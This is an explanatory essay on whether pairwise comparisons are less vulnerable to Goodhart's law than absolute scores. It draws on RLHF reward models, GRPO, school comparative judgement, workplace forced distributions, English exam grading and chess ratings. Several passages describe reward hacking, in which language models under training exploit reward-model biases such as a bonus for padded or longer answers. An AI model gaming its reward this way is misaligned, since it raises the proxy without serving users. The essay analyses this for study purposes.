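# Are relative comparisons less vulnerable to Goodhart's law than absolute scores?

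## What the question means

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that an observed statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For instance, when a school depends on its exam results, its teachers will teach to the exam, and the results become a worse measure of what the pupils have learned.

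Goodhart's law concerns the gap between an objective and a proxy. The objective is what somebody wants more of. People usually can't measure it directly, so they measure a proxy instead. OpenAI gives an example from its own work. Its researchers want to know how helpful a model's answers are, but a person would have to check each answer carefully, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human preferences and use its predictions as the proxy. Gaming means raising the proxy without raising the objective, whether or not anyone intends it. In reinforcement learning, where a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a numerical reward, researchers also call this reward hacking.

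A judge, who may be a person or a model, can produce a proxy by marking each item on its own, say 6 out of 7, or by picking the better of two items. The question is whether picking the better of two holds up longer under pressure than marking each one. This is ambiguous because "relative" can describe several different parts of a process, and "less vulnerable" has at least two senses, so a measure can be less vulnerable in one sense but not another.

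### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four forms, which Garrabrant had set out in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with examples from basketball:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who in the post's example is only 6′3″.
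- Extremal: extreme values of the proxy lie in a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: changing the proxy does not change the objective, because the link between them was never a causal one in that direction. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: people with other goals learn what the proxy is and exploit it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

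The regressional form of Goodhart's law is the simplest and the hardest to avoid. Suppose a proxy equals the objective plus random noise, and both parts follow the same bell curve around zero. An item with a proxy value of 4 then has an objective value of 2 on average, and the other 2 is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of measure avoids this, since any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at the top end. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, treats it as the easiest form to handle, because anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount the score accordingly. Both claims are right, because discounting corrects the estimate of the objective but doesn't remove the noise from the proxy.

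*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal form with a hypothetical language model example in which longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting for its scores yields longer answers that are no better. This could happen whether the people who supplied the training data scored answers or compared them.

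### Scores, comparisons and the missing zero

An absolute score is a number given to one item on its own. A comparison is a judgment of which of two items is better, and it leaves open how good either one is. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training models from human feedback gives an example of each. One annotator reads a sentence about Paris and gives it 4 out of 5. Another reads two answers, "Paris" and a fuller one that mentions the Eiffel Tower, and prefers the fuller one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the preferred answer is, but this rating still describes only the difference between the two answers.

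Every comparison needs a reference, the thing that the judge compares the item with. The reference may stay fixed, come from the same batch as the item, or improve over time. An item's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, depends heavily on the reference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, reports that human labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The same model's win rate fell to about 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, which made GPT-3 a stronger reference.

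To get from comparisons to scores, researchers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a score r and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two items with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The formula can also convert a win rate into a lead. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 1.73 points, and its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with examples corresponds to about 0.90. This puts GPT-3 with examples about 0.84 points above plain GPT-3. Under the model's assumptions, it should beat plain GPT-3 about 70% of the time, an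 estimate that doesn't require comparing the two directly.

If A has 3 points and B has 1, adding 10 to every score gives them 13 and 11. The difference is still 2, so the predicted chance that A wins is still 88%, and the predictions for every other pair also stay the same. No number of comparisons can therefore show whether the true scores are 3 and 1 or 13 and 11. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), states the general result that pairwise data identify only differences in reward.

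Researchers have to set the zero point themselves. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model's scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged zero. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier paper on the same kind of training, rescaled the rewards so that the starting model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1. A reward of zero therefore means "as good as a typical human demonstration" for InstructGPT and "as good as the starting model's typical output" in the earlier paper, but it doesn't mean "good enough" in either case.

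The constant added to the scores can also differ between prompts. Labelers in these projects compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every poem about a goldfish and subtracting 10 from every answer about South African politics would leave every predicted verdict unchanged. The comparisons alone give no reason to treat a 3 on one prompt as equal to a 3 on another.

All these cases lack an anchor, a fixed point that gives a score the same meaning at different times and for different groups. Without one, scores can drift, because comparisons within a pool stay the same if every item in it gets worse by the same amount.

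The formula also assumes that comparisons are transitive. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's score exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, so A must usually beat C. Real judgements can be intransitive, with C usually beating A, and then no set of scores can reproduce them. Lambert notes that human preferences can become intransitive when the material is complex. A Bradley-Terry fit will still return a score for each item, but the scores won't show that the judgements were intransitive.

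### Three stages at which a measure can be relative

Calling a system relative may mean that its judges make comparisons, that its optimizer (the procedure that improves the model) maximizes a relative quantity, or that its builders report results as ranks or win rates. These choices are largely independent, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, people compare answers, but the language model is trained to maximize a score. The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt at a time, from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team then used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model outputs a single number for any prompt and answer, and the team trained the language model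 to maximize that number. They added a penalty for straying too far from its starting point, because a model can over-optimize a learned reward.

In that last step, the language model produces one answer, the reward model gives it a single score, say 2.3, and training pushes the score up without comparing answers. The method therefore uses comparisons to collect data but optimizes an absolute score. Results can be reported either way, however the model was trained, and the InstructGPT team did both. They published win rates against a fixed baseline model from near the middle of their range, and also had labelers rate each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7.

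Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, can work the other way round. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it for its DeepSeekMath model. For each prompt the model under training writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward. In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the reward comes from a verifier, a program that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. That is an absolute score in the plainest sense. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

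advantage of answer i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets only +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The verifier gives a correct answer a reward of 1 in both cases, but the training signal for it is three times stronger when most of the other answers are wrong. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and there is no training signal. Adding 10 to all eight rewards would not change the advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the verifier's zero point.

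Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers agree, since their standard deviation is small. Other researchers have proposed dropping the division for this reason, but doing so also puts less weight on hard questions that only a few of the answers got right, and those may be the ones worth learning from.

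The two methods can also be combined. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of this kind of training, describes GRPO running on a reward model's scores. If that reward model was trained on people's comparisons, the process turns comparisons into absolute scores, then turns those into relative scores within a group. Calling such a system relative or absolute is not very informative without saying which stage is meant.

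### Two senses of "less vulnerable"

Suppose three essays deserve 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, but the judge adds three marks to any essay with padding in it. If all three writers pad, the marks are 8, 9 and 10, and the best essay still wins. If only the weakest writer pads, the marks are 8, 6 and 7, and the worst essay wins. The winner's mark is three points too high in both cases.

The question can mean whether the reported number is inflated, having risen by more than the objective has, or whether the selected item is worse by the objective than it should be. A format may do well on one of these and badly on the other. A bare ranking contains no number to inflate, but it may still have the wrong item at the top. Converting the comparisons into a win rate produces a number that can be inflated like any other.

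*Goodhart Taxonomy* makes the same distinction in its advice on the regressional form. When noise is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, even though its score overstates its worth. To estimate that worth accurately, one can use a different proxy with independent errors, as people do when they set aside part of their data for testing.

The problem is worse when the measure leads to a bad choice, though the severity varies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. If huge errors are not rare enough, selecting hard on the measure favors items that rank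 at the top because of their errors. OpenAI's researchers encountered the strong form when training models to summarize text. The true objective began to fall once they had optimized far enough against a learned reward. A claim that comparisons resist Goodhart's law better could thus mean that they produce less inflated numbers, delay the point at which further selection stops helping, or prevent it from doing harm.

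There are three positions on this question. The first is that comparisons are harder to game, because a judge who must choose between two items cannot be generous to both. The second is that absolute scores are safer, because a score tied to a fixed standard keeps its meaning when the competition changes. The third is that the format makes no difference, because the same judge, with the same blind spots, produces both the scores and the comparisons.

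## The case that comparisons are harder to game

Supporters of comparisons argue that a judge cannot be generous to both items. They also argue that people find comparing easier than rating, that errors common to both items cancel out, and that the win rates in a closed group cannot all rise together.

### Whether comparing is easier than rating

An examiner who gives an essay 13 marks out of 16 has to remember what a 13 looks like, and two examiners may remember it differently. But examiners only need to read two essays to choose the better one.

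The theory behind this practice dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to build a scale out of nothing but verdicts of "better" and "worse". He started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several days will not always prefer the same one, so the impression that a sample makes must vary from one occasion to the next. Thurstone treated each impression as a draw from a bell curve around the sample's typical value, S. Whichever sample makes the stronger impression on the day wins. The distance between two samples then follows from how often one beats the other:

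S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the two impressions vary, r is the correlation between their errors when a judge looks at both, and x₁₂ is the win rate converted into standard deviations of a bell curve (0 for 50%, 1 for 84%). If A beats B 84% of the time, with both σ values equal to 1 and r equal to 0, then A lies 1.41 units above B. The Bradley-Terry model also converts win rates into distances, but uses a sigmoid in place of the bell curve.

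Thurstone later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that the unit of this scale is "frankly subjective" but that the method allows formal checks of consistency. For example, the distance from A to C should equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A single score per item allows no such check. Researchers in educational assessment also credit Thurstone with the claim that people are better at comparing than at rating. His law doesn't depend on that claim, which needs separate evidence.

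Much of the evidence comes from schools. In comparative judgement, teachers pick the better essay in each of many pairs, and software turns their choices into a scale. Researchers then report the scale's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays rather than error. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners. An earlier study of writing by 11-year-olds put the reliability of ordinary marking by one examiner between 0.61 and 0.73.

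Their method was adaptive: the software used the results so far to choose the next pairs, matching essays that seemed close in quality. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, a British exams organisation, found in 2015 that adaptive pairing can itself inflate the reliability figure. Suppose that all the essays are equally good and the judges toss coins. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck moves up the scale and is then paired with others that were also lucky. It wins about half of these comparisons, which is enough against high-scoring opponents to keep it near the top. The finished scale therefore shows differences in quality that don't exist. Even *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, an article sympathetic to the method, traces the problem to the adaptive part of the algorithm.

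Pairing essays at random avoids this. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, did so with 150 English essays from a national exam that pupils in England take at 16. Fifteen examiners took part, and the researchers discarded the verdicts of one who judged very differently from the rest. Reliability was 0.87 with about 19 comparisons per essay, 0.75 with ten, and only 0.38 with four.

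Some of the same examiners also tried a quick form of absolute marking on another 150 essays with the same distribution of marks. They placed each essay in a broad level for content and another for accuracy, without choosing an exact mark within either level. Reliability was 0.63 for one examiner's marks and 0.84 for the average of three examiners' marks. For 1,000 essays, three quick marks each would take 157 hours, while 19 comparisons each would take 568 hours. The two methods predicted the pupils' marks on a second essay about equally well, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.74. Walland and Benton warn that the reliability figures are not strictly comparable, because they had to calculate them differently for the two methods. They suggest that comparative judgement may owe its success to using several judges and asking for an overall impression. If so, much of its lead over ordinary marking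 comes from using many judges instead of one.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, reports a similar test for reward models. Annotators rated two answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much, with no option to call a tie. Comparing picked up finer differences, as the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. But they agreed less on the raw comparisons than on the helpfulness ratings (0.489 versus 0.791, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on the comparisons rose to 0.878 after the team removed outlying verdicts and pairs without a clear winner.

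The team then trained reward models on both kinds of data, starting from the same language model each time. It tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
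| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The combined model reached 94.1 when the team pushed its weights further in the direction the second stage of training had moved them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded, including how strongly they preferred the winner. If anything, the test should have suited comparisons, since models only had to pick the better of two answers. However, the annotators compared the answers just after rating them, so the ratings may have shaped their preferences.

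Wang and colleagues also trained models to read both answers together and name the better one. None scored above 90.0. The researchers suspect that this task is harder because the model must in effect score each answer and then compare the scores. If they are right, comparing is no easier than rating for at least some judges.

Better consistency would help mainly with the regressional form of Goodhart's law. An item that scores 4 points above average is really about 1.5 points above it if reliability is 0.38, and about 3.5 points above it if reliability is 0.87. But a judge who always prefers the longer essay is perfectly consistent, and adding 18 more judges with the same preference would not remove that bias. The school studies also couldn't show how writers would adapt to comparative judgement. Walland and Benton's examiners, for instance, compared essays that pupils had written for ordinary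 marking.

### Errors that both items share

Suppose two raters mark essays A and B. The lenient one would give A 8 and B 7, and the harsh one would give A 5 and B 4. If the harsh rater marks only A and the lenient one marks only B, B wins 7 to 5, even though both raters think A is better. If either rater had compared the two essays, A would have won, because a rater's leniency raises both scores by the same amount and doesn't change which is higher.

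Thurstone described the same effect within a single judge. A judge in a generous mood will think better than usual of both samples. The two impressions are then positively correlated (r in his formula is above zero), so the difference between them is less noisy. If both impressions vary by σ, their difference varies by 1.41σ when r is 0 but by only 0.63σ when r is 0.8. He also described the opposite effect, in which an unusually good sample makes the one beside it look worse, and side-by-side judging can bring in other biases. For complex items such as handwriting and children's drawings, Thurstone thought it safe to set r to zero, which would leave no shared error to cancel.

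Absolute scores can also cancel out a rater's leniency. If the lenient rater marks both essays, the better one still gets the higher mark, 8 against 7. An exam board could instead subtract each rater's average mark, provided that each rater marks enough essays of similar quality. The advantage of a comparison is that it guarantees that the same judge sees both items.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out the mathematics of this argument for reward models. They assume that the average reward for answer a to prompt x has two parts:

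r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

The function f contains everything that separates one answer from another. The function b contains whatever affects all answers to a prompt equally, such as a topic that the rater enjoys. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt removes b:

r(x, a) − r(x, a′) = f(x, a) − f(x, a′)

A rater's leniency is part of b only if the same rater marks every answer to the prompt. If the harsh rater marks A and the lenient one marks B, the result is 5 − 7 = −2, which still includes the difference in their leniency.

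Lee and colleagues compare two ways of learning from the same numerical scores. One fits a function to the scores themselves, and the other fits it to the differences between scores for the same prompt. Suppose, for example, that the learner has only two functions to choose from. The true one gives A 1 and B 0, and the wrong one gives A 4 and B 5. If the offset b adds 5 to both true scores, the observed scores are 6 and 5. The true function misses each by 5, for a total squared error of 50. The wrong one misses by 2 and 0, for a total of 4, so fitting the scores selects the function that ranks B first. But the true function matches the observed difference of 1, while the wrong one gives −1, so fitting the differences selects the true function.

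Their general result for a finite set of candidate functions puts an upper bound on each method's error. The error here is the average squared mistake in predicting how answers to the same prompt differ. Leaving out constant factors, except for the 2 in front of ε, the bounds are:

Fitting scores: 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/Nₓ + σ²/N] · log(M/δ)

Fitting differences: [F²/Nₓ + (σ² + F·R)/N] · log(M/δ)

Nₓ is the number of prompts, and N is the total number of scored answers. M is the number of candidate functions, F is the largest absolute value any of them takes, R is the largest possible reward, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

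ε is the average squared gap between the rewards and the candidate that fits them best. In the example it is 2, because the wrong function's squared gaps on the two answers add up to 4. More data doesn't reduce ε, and b alone can make it large. The second bound doesn't include ε because the differences don't contain b.

The second improvement is that the F·R term shrinks with the total number of answers instead of the number of prompts, so 64 answers per prompt make it 64 times smaller. This matters most when average reward varies a lot between prompts but reward varies little between answers to the same prompt. Both bounds keep the F²/Nₓ term, because more answers to familiar prompts provide little information about new prompts.

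Neither method is always better when the reward model is linear, meaning that it scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Taking differences between scores still removes b, but it also discards the information in their level. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the only feature equals 2 for a rare kind of answer and 1 for all the others. If b is zero, every score carries information about the feature's weight, but a pair of answers of the same kind carries none, because its expected difference is zero whatever the weight is. If the rare kind makes up 1% of answers, only about 2% of pairs are informative. The paper also gives an example in which comparisons do better, because a rare feature of the prompt makes the scores hard to fit but doesn't affect which answer is better.

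In simulations without b, fitting the scores led to better choices whenever the data contained at least some answers of the rarer kind. As b grew, fitting the differences became the better method. Lee and colleagues then tried both methods on answers from a small language model, using scores from three existing reward models. Fitting the differences did better with all three once each training prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512 answers per prompt, it reduced the average shortfall from the best available answer by 9.7% to 24.0%. Human labelers usually judge far fewer answers per prompt, and InstructGPT's ranked nine at most.

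Comparing answers doesn't remove an error that depends on the answer itself. If a judge adds three marks for padding, those marks are part of f and remain in full when the judge compares a padded answer with a plain one. This is a serious limit, because a language model in training usually chooses its answers but not its prompts, so it could never have gamed b directly. Removing b can still make the reward model more accurate, with fewer mistakes for training to exploit, but it doesn't remove the bonus for padding. The experiment with three reward models couldn't test for such errors, because it treated the models' scores as the truth.

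### Why a closed pool cannot inflate

Every comparison produces one win and one loss, or a tie that counts as half a win for each side. If ten models are compared with each other and each appears in the same number of comparisons, their average win rate is exactly 50%, however biased the judge is. A model that raises its win rate by padding its answers must therefore lower the win rates of other models, whereas absolute scores would allow all ten to get full marks. The average is fixed only when the models are compared with each other. InstructGPT's 85% win rate was measured against plain GPT-3, an outside reference, and a win rate of that kind can rise to 100%.

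Score inflation is a familiar problem for employers because supervisors tend to give most of their staff high ratings. Some firms have responded with a forced distribution, which fixes how many people can receive each grade. At General Electric, under chief executive Jack Welch, each supervisor had to identify the top 20% and bottom 10% of the team every year.

Economists analyse such schemes as tournaments. In "Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts" (1981), Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen studied workers who compete for fixed prizes, with the larger going to whoever produces more. The gap between the prizes provides the incentive. If an extra hour of work raises someone's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, and the winner gets €1,000 more than the loser, that hour is worth €30. An easy year that raises everyone's output equally doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, and a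 generous supervisor cannot hand out more first prizes. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that, in a standard model of pay, comparing workers is useful only if their results share some source of luck, because otherwise it just makes each worker's pay depend on their colleagues' luck as well as their own.

Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013), in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, tested a forced distribution in the laboratory. Berger's doctoral thesis gives the details. Each group had one supervisor and three workers, who counted the sevens in blocks of random digits. After each round, the supervisor saw everyone's output and graded each worker from 1, which earned a €10 bonus, to 5, which earned nothing. Supervisors earned more when their workers produced more, and the bonuses cost them nothing. In 32 groups, supervisors could grade as they liked. In another 32, they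 had to give one worker a 1 or 2, one a 3, and one a 4 or 5.

Supervisors who could choose freely gave a 1 or 2 in 82% of cases, and even the weakest worker in the group got one of these grades about 60% of the time. Output was 5.6% higher under the forced distribution over the first eight rounds. A likely reason, according to the thesis, is that when supervisors graded freely, workers who got the top grade without being the best in their group went on to produce less than similar workers who got a 2 or 3. The forced distribution therefore improved the objective, output, as well as stopping grade inflation. This experiment is some of the best evidence that comparisons are harder to game.

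Lazear pointed out in a 1989 paper that a worker can also win a tournament by making the others do worse. When Berger and colleagues let workers sabotage each other in versions of the experiment, they found significantly more sabotage under the forced distribution, and the scheme now lowered performance. With absolute grades, a worker has much less to gain from spoiling a colleague's work. The average rank in a group stays the same however much sabotage there is, so it doesn't show that total output has fallen.

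Collusion is the other known weakness. Two equally good workers each win half the time whether they both work hard or both take it easy, so they would be better off agreeing to take it easy. Their ranks would not reveal the agreement, but an employer who recorded absolute output would see it fall at once. The agreement would also be fragile, especially in a large group, because each worker could gain by secretly working harder.

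A pool can also get worse without any agreement. GRPO, the training method that scores each answer against others in its group, creates a small closed pool for every prompt, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers, two of them padded, and the reward model adds three points for padding. The padded answers get the same advantage they would get if they were the only correct ones, so training makes padding more common. Once all eight answers are padded, every advantage is zero, and training has no signal to remove the padding.

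## The case that absolute scores are safer

Supporters of absolute scores argue that a comparison discards information about how good each item is, and that people need this information to notice a failure. For example, if two workers agree to take it easy, their ranks stay the same, and people can detect the drop only by counting their output.

### What a comparison leaves out

A judge who can only pick a winner cannot reject both items. Suppose a patient asks for the highest safe dose of a drug, and a model writes two answers, one giving ten times the true limit and the other five times. The judge will pick the second. Training then makes answers like it more likely, and the developers record a win. If the judge had given both answers 1 out of 10, the developers could have withheld them and seen that the model needed work.

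One reply is to also ask the judge whether the winner is acceptable. The answer is a very coarse absolute score, which restores the distinction between good enough and not good enough. But it brings back the weakness that comparisons were supposed to avoid, since a lenient judge can say yes every time.

Comparisons also don't put different prompts, groups or years on a common scale. A model that wins 70% of its comparisons on poems and 70% on tax questions may write excellent poems and bad tax advice, if its rival's tax advice is even worse. Its developers can't tell from the win rates where to put their effort.

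A narrow win also counts as much as a wide one, so selecting by win rate can favor the worse model. Suppose the reference answer is always worth 2.0. One model always writes answers worth 2.1, while another writes answers worth 9 in 90% of cases and answers worth 1 in the other 10%. The second model averages 8.2, but a reliable judge would give it a win rate of 90%, compared with 100% for the first. Selecting by win rate would therefore pick the first model, even though its answers are much worse on average.

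GRPO has the same problem when its groups are small, even if the rewards are absolute scores. In a group of two answers with rewards of 2.0 and 2.1, the mean is 2.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the better answer gets an advantage of +1. It would also get +1 if the rewards were 2.0 and 9.

Counting how many pairs are ordered wrongly also ignores how serious each mistake is. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of three answers that deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1. Swapping the first two is a more serious error than swapping the last two, but each swap gets one pair wrong. They therefore trained their own reward model with larger penalties for reversing pairs that were further apart in score.

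Judges can provide some of this information by recording how strongly they prefer the winner, which improved the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on comparisons. Repeated comparisons can also reveal the margin, as in Thurstone's method, but only if the judges are inconsistent. A perfectly consistent judge would give the answer worth 2.1 and the answer worth 9 the same win rate of 100%.

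Finally, comparisons don't show whether all the items have become worse or better together. This is one reason models that train against each other can keep taking turns winning without improving overall.

### Exam grades in England

England's school exams have had the last of these problems on a national scale. Pupils take GCSEs at 16, and many take A levels at 18. Examiners give each paper a mark, and the exam boards set grade boundaries, which are the lowest marks that earn each grade. A grade is an absolute score if the boards set the boundaries according to the quality of the work, but it is relative if they set them so that a fixed share of pupils gets each grade, even though the marks are still absolute.

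A-level grades were mostly relative at first. Ofqual's *GCSEs and A Levels in Summer 2012* (2012), a policy paper from England's exam regulator, describes national guidelines from 1963 that gave an A to 10% of entries and a B to the next 15%. In 1987 a government council asked the exam boards to rely on examiners' judgement of the work instead. By 2009 the share of entries with an A had reached 26.7%.

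Nobody could say how much of that rise reflected real improvement. Glenys Stacey, then head of Ofqual, said in May 2011 that pupils might simply be working hard and getting good teaching. The next year she called the grade inflation "virtually impossible to justify", as the education magazine Tes reported in *Exam boards once more fail to make the grade*.

Newton's (2020) report for Ofqual, *Maintaining Standards*, describes several ways in which gaming can inflate absolute grades without pupils learning more. When two neighbouring marks seem equally plausible as a grade boundary, examiners tend to choose the lower one, and these small concessions may have added up over decades. Teachers also learn which topics rarely come up and stop teaching them, or train pupils to reproduce whatever the mark scheme rewards.

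Ofqual responded by making grades more relative again. Under a policy called comparable outcomes, roughly the same proportion of pupils should get each grade as in the previous year, after an adjustment for how able the year group is. For A levels, the boards predict the new group's grades from its GCSE results, based on how earlier pupils' GCSE results related to their A-level grades. For GCSEs, they use tests that pupils took at the end of primary school. They then look for grade boundaries that give roughly the predicted share of pupils at each grade.

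The boards applied the policy to new A levels in 2010 and to new GCSEs in 2011. The share of A-level entries with an A or better was 27.0% in both years. The GCSE results allow a rough comparison, because some subjects kept their old syllabuses in 2011 and the boards graded those as before. Between 2010 and 2011, the share of grades at C or above rose from 68.1% to 69.7% in subjects with old syllabuses and fell from 70.7% to 70.4% in those with new ones. The policy never fixed the shares completely. Benton (2016), in *Comparable Outcomes*, notes that boards could depart from a prediction by about one percentage point in large GCSE subjects without giving a reason, and that 37 of 220 GCSE awards exceeded the permitted margin in 2015.

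Keeping the share of A* grades steady controlled grade inflation, but it didn't stop gaming from giving the top grades to the wrong pupils. Newton imagines a pupil whose work is just good enough for an A*. Teachers at other schools find a way to game the exam, and their pupils' marks go up. The board raises the A* boundary by one mark to keep the share steady, and the first pupil gets an A.

The policy also made real improvement hard to see. Ofqual said in its 2012 paper that comparable outcomes were appropriate only if teaching and learning had not substantially improved or declined nationally. But grades that the boards hold steady can't show whether that condition is met. Stacey acknowledged the difficulty in a letter to the education secretary, Michael Gove, which Tes quoted in *Is there no way up for results?*. She also warned the head of Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, not to expect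 results to rise every year. According to Benton, Ofsted's annual report for 2014 nevertheless cited three years of flat GCSE results as evidence that improvement in secondary schools had stalled.

Newton writes that applying comparable outcomes indefinitely would prevent grade inflation but also stop grades from ever reflecting a genuine rise in attainment. Ofqual therefore requires it only when a qualification changes and for a couple of years afterwards. After that, examiners may again recommend grade boundaries that change the share of students getting each grade, but exam boards have lost so much confidence in examiners' judgement that they tend to defer to the statistical predictions.

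Ofqual needed evidence from outside the grades, so in 2017 it introduced the National Reference Test. Each February and March, pupils at more than 300 schools take a one-hour test in English or maths. Burge and Benson (2026) explain in *National Reference Test results digest 2026* how results are linked across years. Each subject has eight versions of the test, and every question appears in two of them. Many questions also return from one year to the next, so a statistical model can place the pupils of all ten years on one scale. In 2017, 19.9% of pupils got a grade 7 or higher in GCSE maths, where 9 is the top grade. The researchers found the level of ability that 19.9% of that year's pupils had reached, and they now estimate what percentage of pupils reach the same level each year.

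| Pupils reaching the 2017 standard | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, grade 7 or above | 19.9% | 24.4% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| English, grade 4 or above | 69.9% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

Relative grades hide shared declines like the fall in maths performance between 2020 and 2023. Ofqual (2023) announced that a typical pupil would be just as likely to get a given grade as before the pandemic, "even if their performance in the assessments is a little weaker". This was a reasonable way to treat pupils who had missed school, but it meant the grades could not show how much they had missed.

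In August 2026 the test affected grades for the first time. Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) concludes that the improvement in maths at grade 7 was genuine, and Ofqual told the boards to set lower boundaries for grades 5 to 9 than they otherwise would have. The share of GCSE maths results at grade 7 or above rose from 21.5% to 22.3%, as Whittaker (2026) reported in *GCSE results day 2026*. Ofqual had not adjusted grades in earlier years when test results were also well above their 2017 level. It attributed the rise by 2019 to teachers getting used to a new exam, and in 2024 and 2025 it wanted evidence of a longer trend.

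English shows that an anchor is useful only if somebody acts on it. The share of pupils at the grade 4 standard was 3.8 percentage points lower in 2026 than in 2017, a statistically significant fall, and had been between 65.1% and 66.9% every year since 2022. Ofqual decided that this was not yet a clear and sustained trend and left the boundaries unchanged. The share of actual GCSE English results at grade 4 or above rose from 70.6% to 71.4% that summer.

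Nobody has much to gain from a high score on the reference test, which is also an advantage, though it has little to do with the test being absolute. Ofqual's *The National Reference Test teachers and headteachers guide* calls it a "no-stakes" test, with no results for individual pupils or schools. That helps the test stay accurate, but pupils may not try. Those who took it in 2026 reported less effort than those in 2017, and Ofqual estimates that this explains part, but not most, of the fall in English results.

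### Why chess ratings drift

Chess ratings come entirely from comparisons, and for most of their history they have had nothing like the reference test. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, uses the Elo system. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A player with a 200-point lead should score 76%, counting a draw as half a win. After each game, a player's rating changes by

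change = K × (actual score − expected score)

where K sets how fast ratings move. If both players have the same K, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser gives up. Two juniors who improve at the same rate and play only each other will therefore keep the same ratings on average, however strong they become.

Rating points enter the pool mostly with new players, so a newcomer's first rating affects everyone else. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report by a consultant to FIDE, found that many newcomers started too low. In five years of games, players rated near 1000 were expected to score 8% against opponents rated near 1400, but they scored 19%. With a K of 20, a 1400-rated player lost about 2.2 points in an average game against them (20 × 0.11). This left the player slightly underrated, so they took points from their next opponent, and the effect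 gradually spread up the list.

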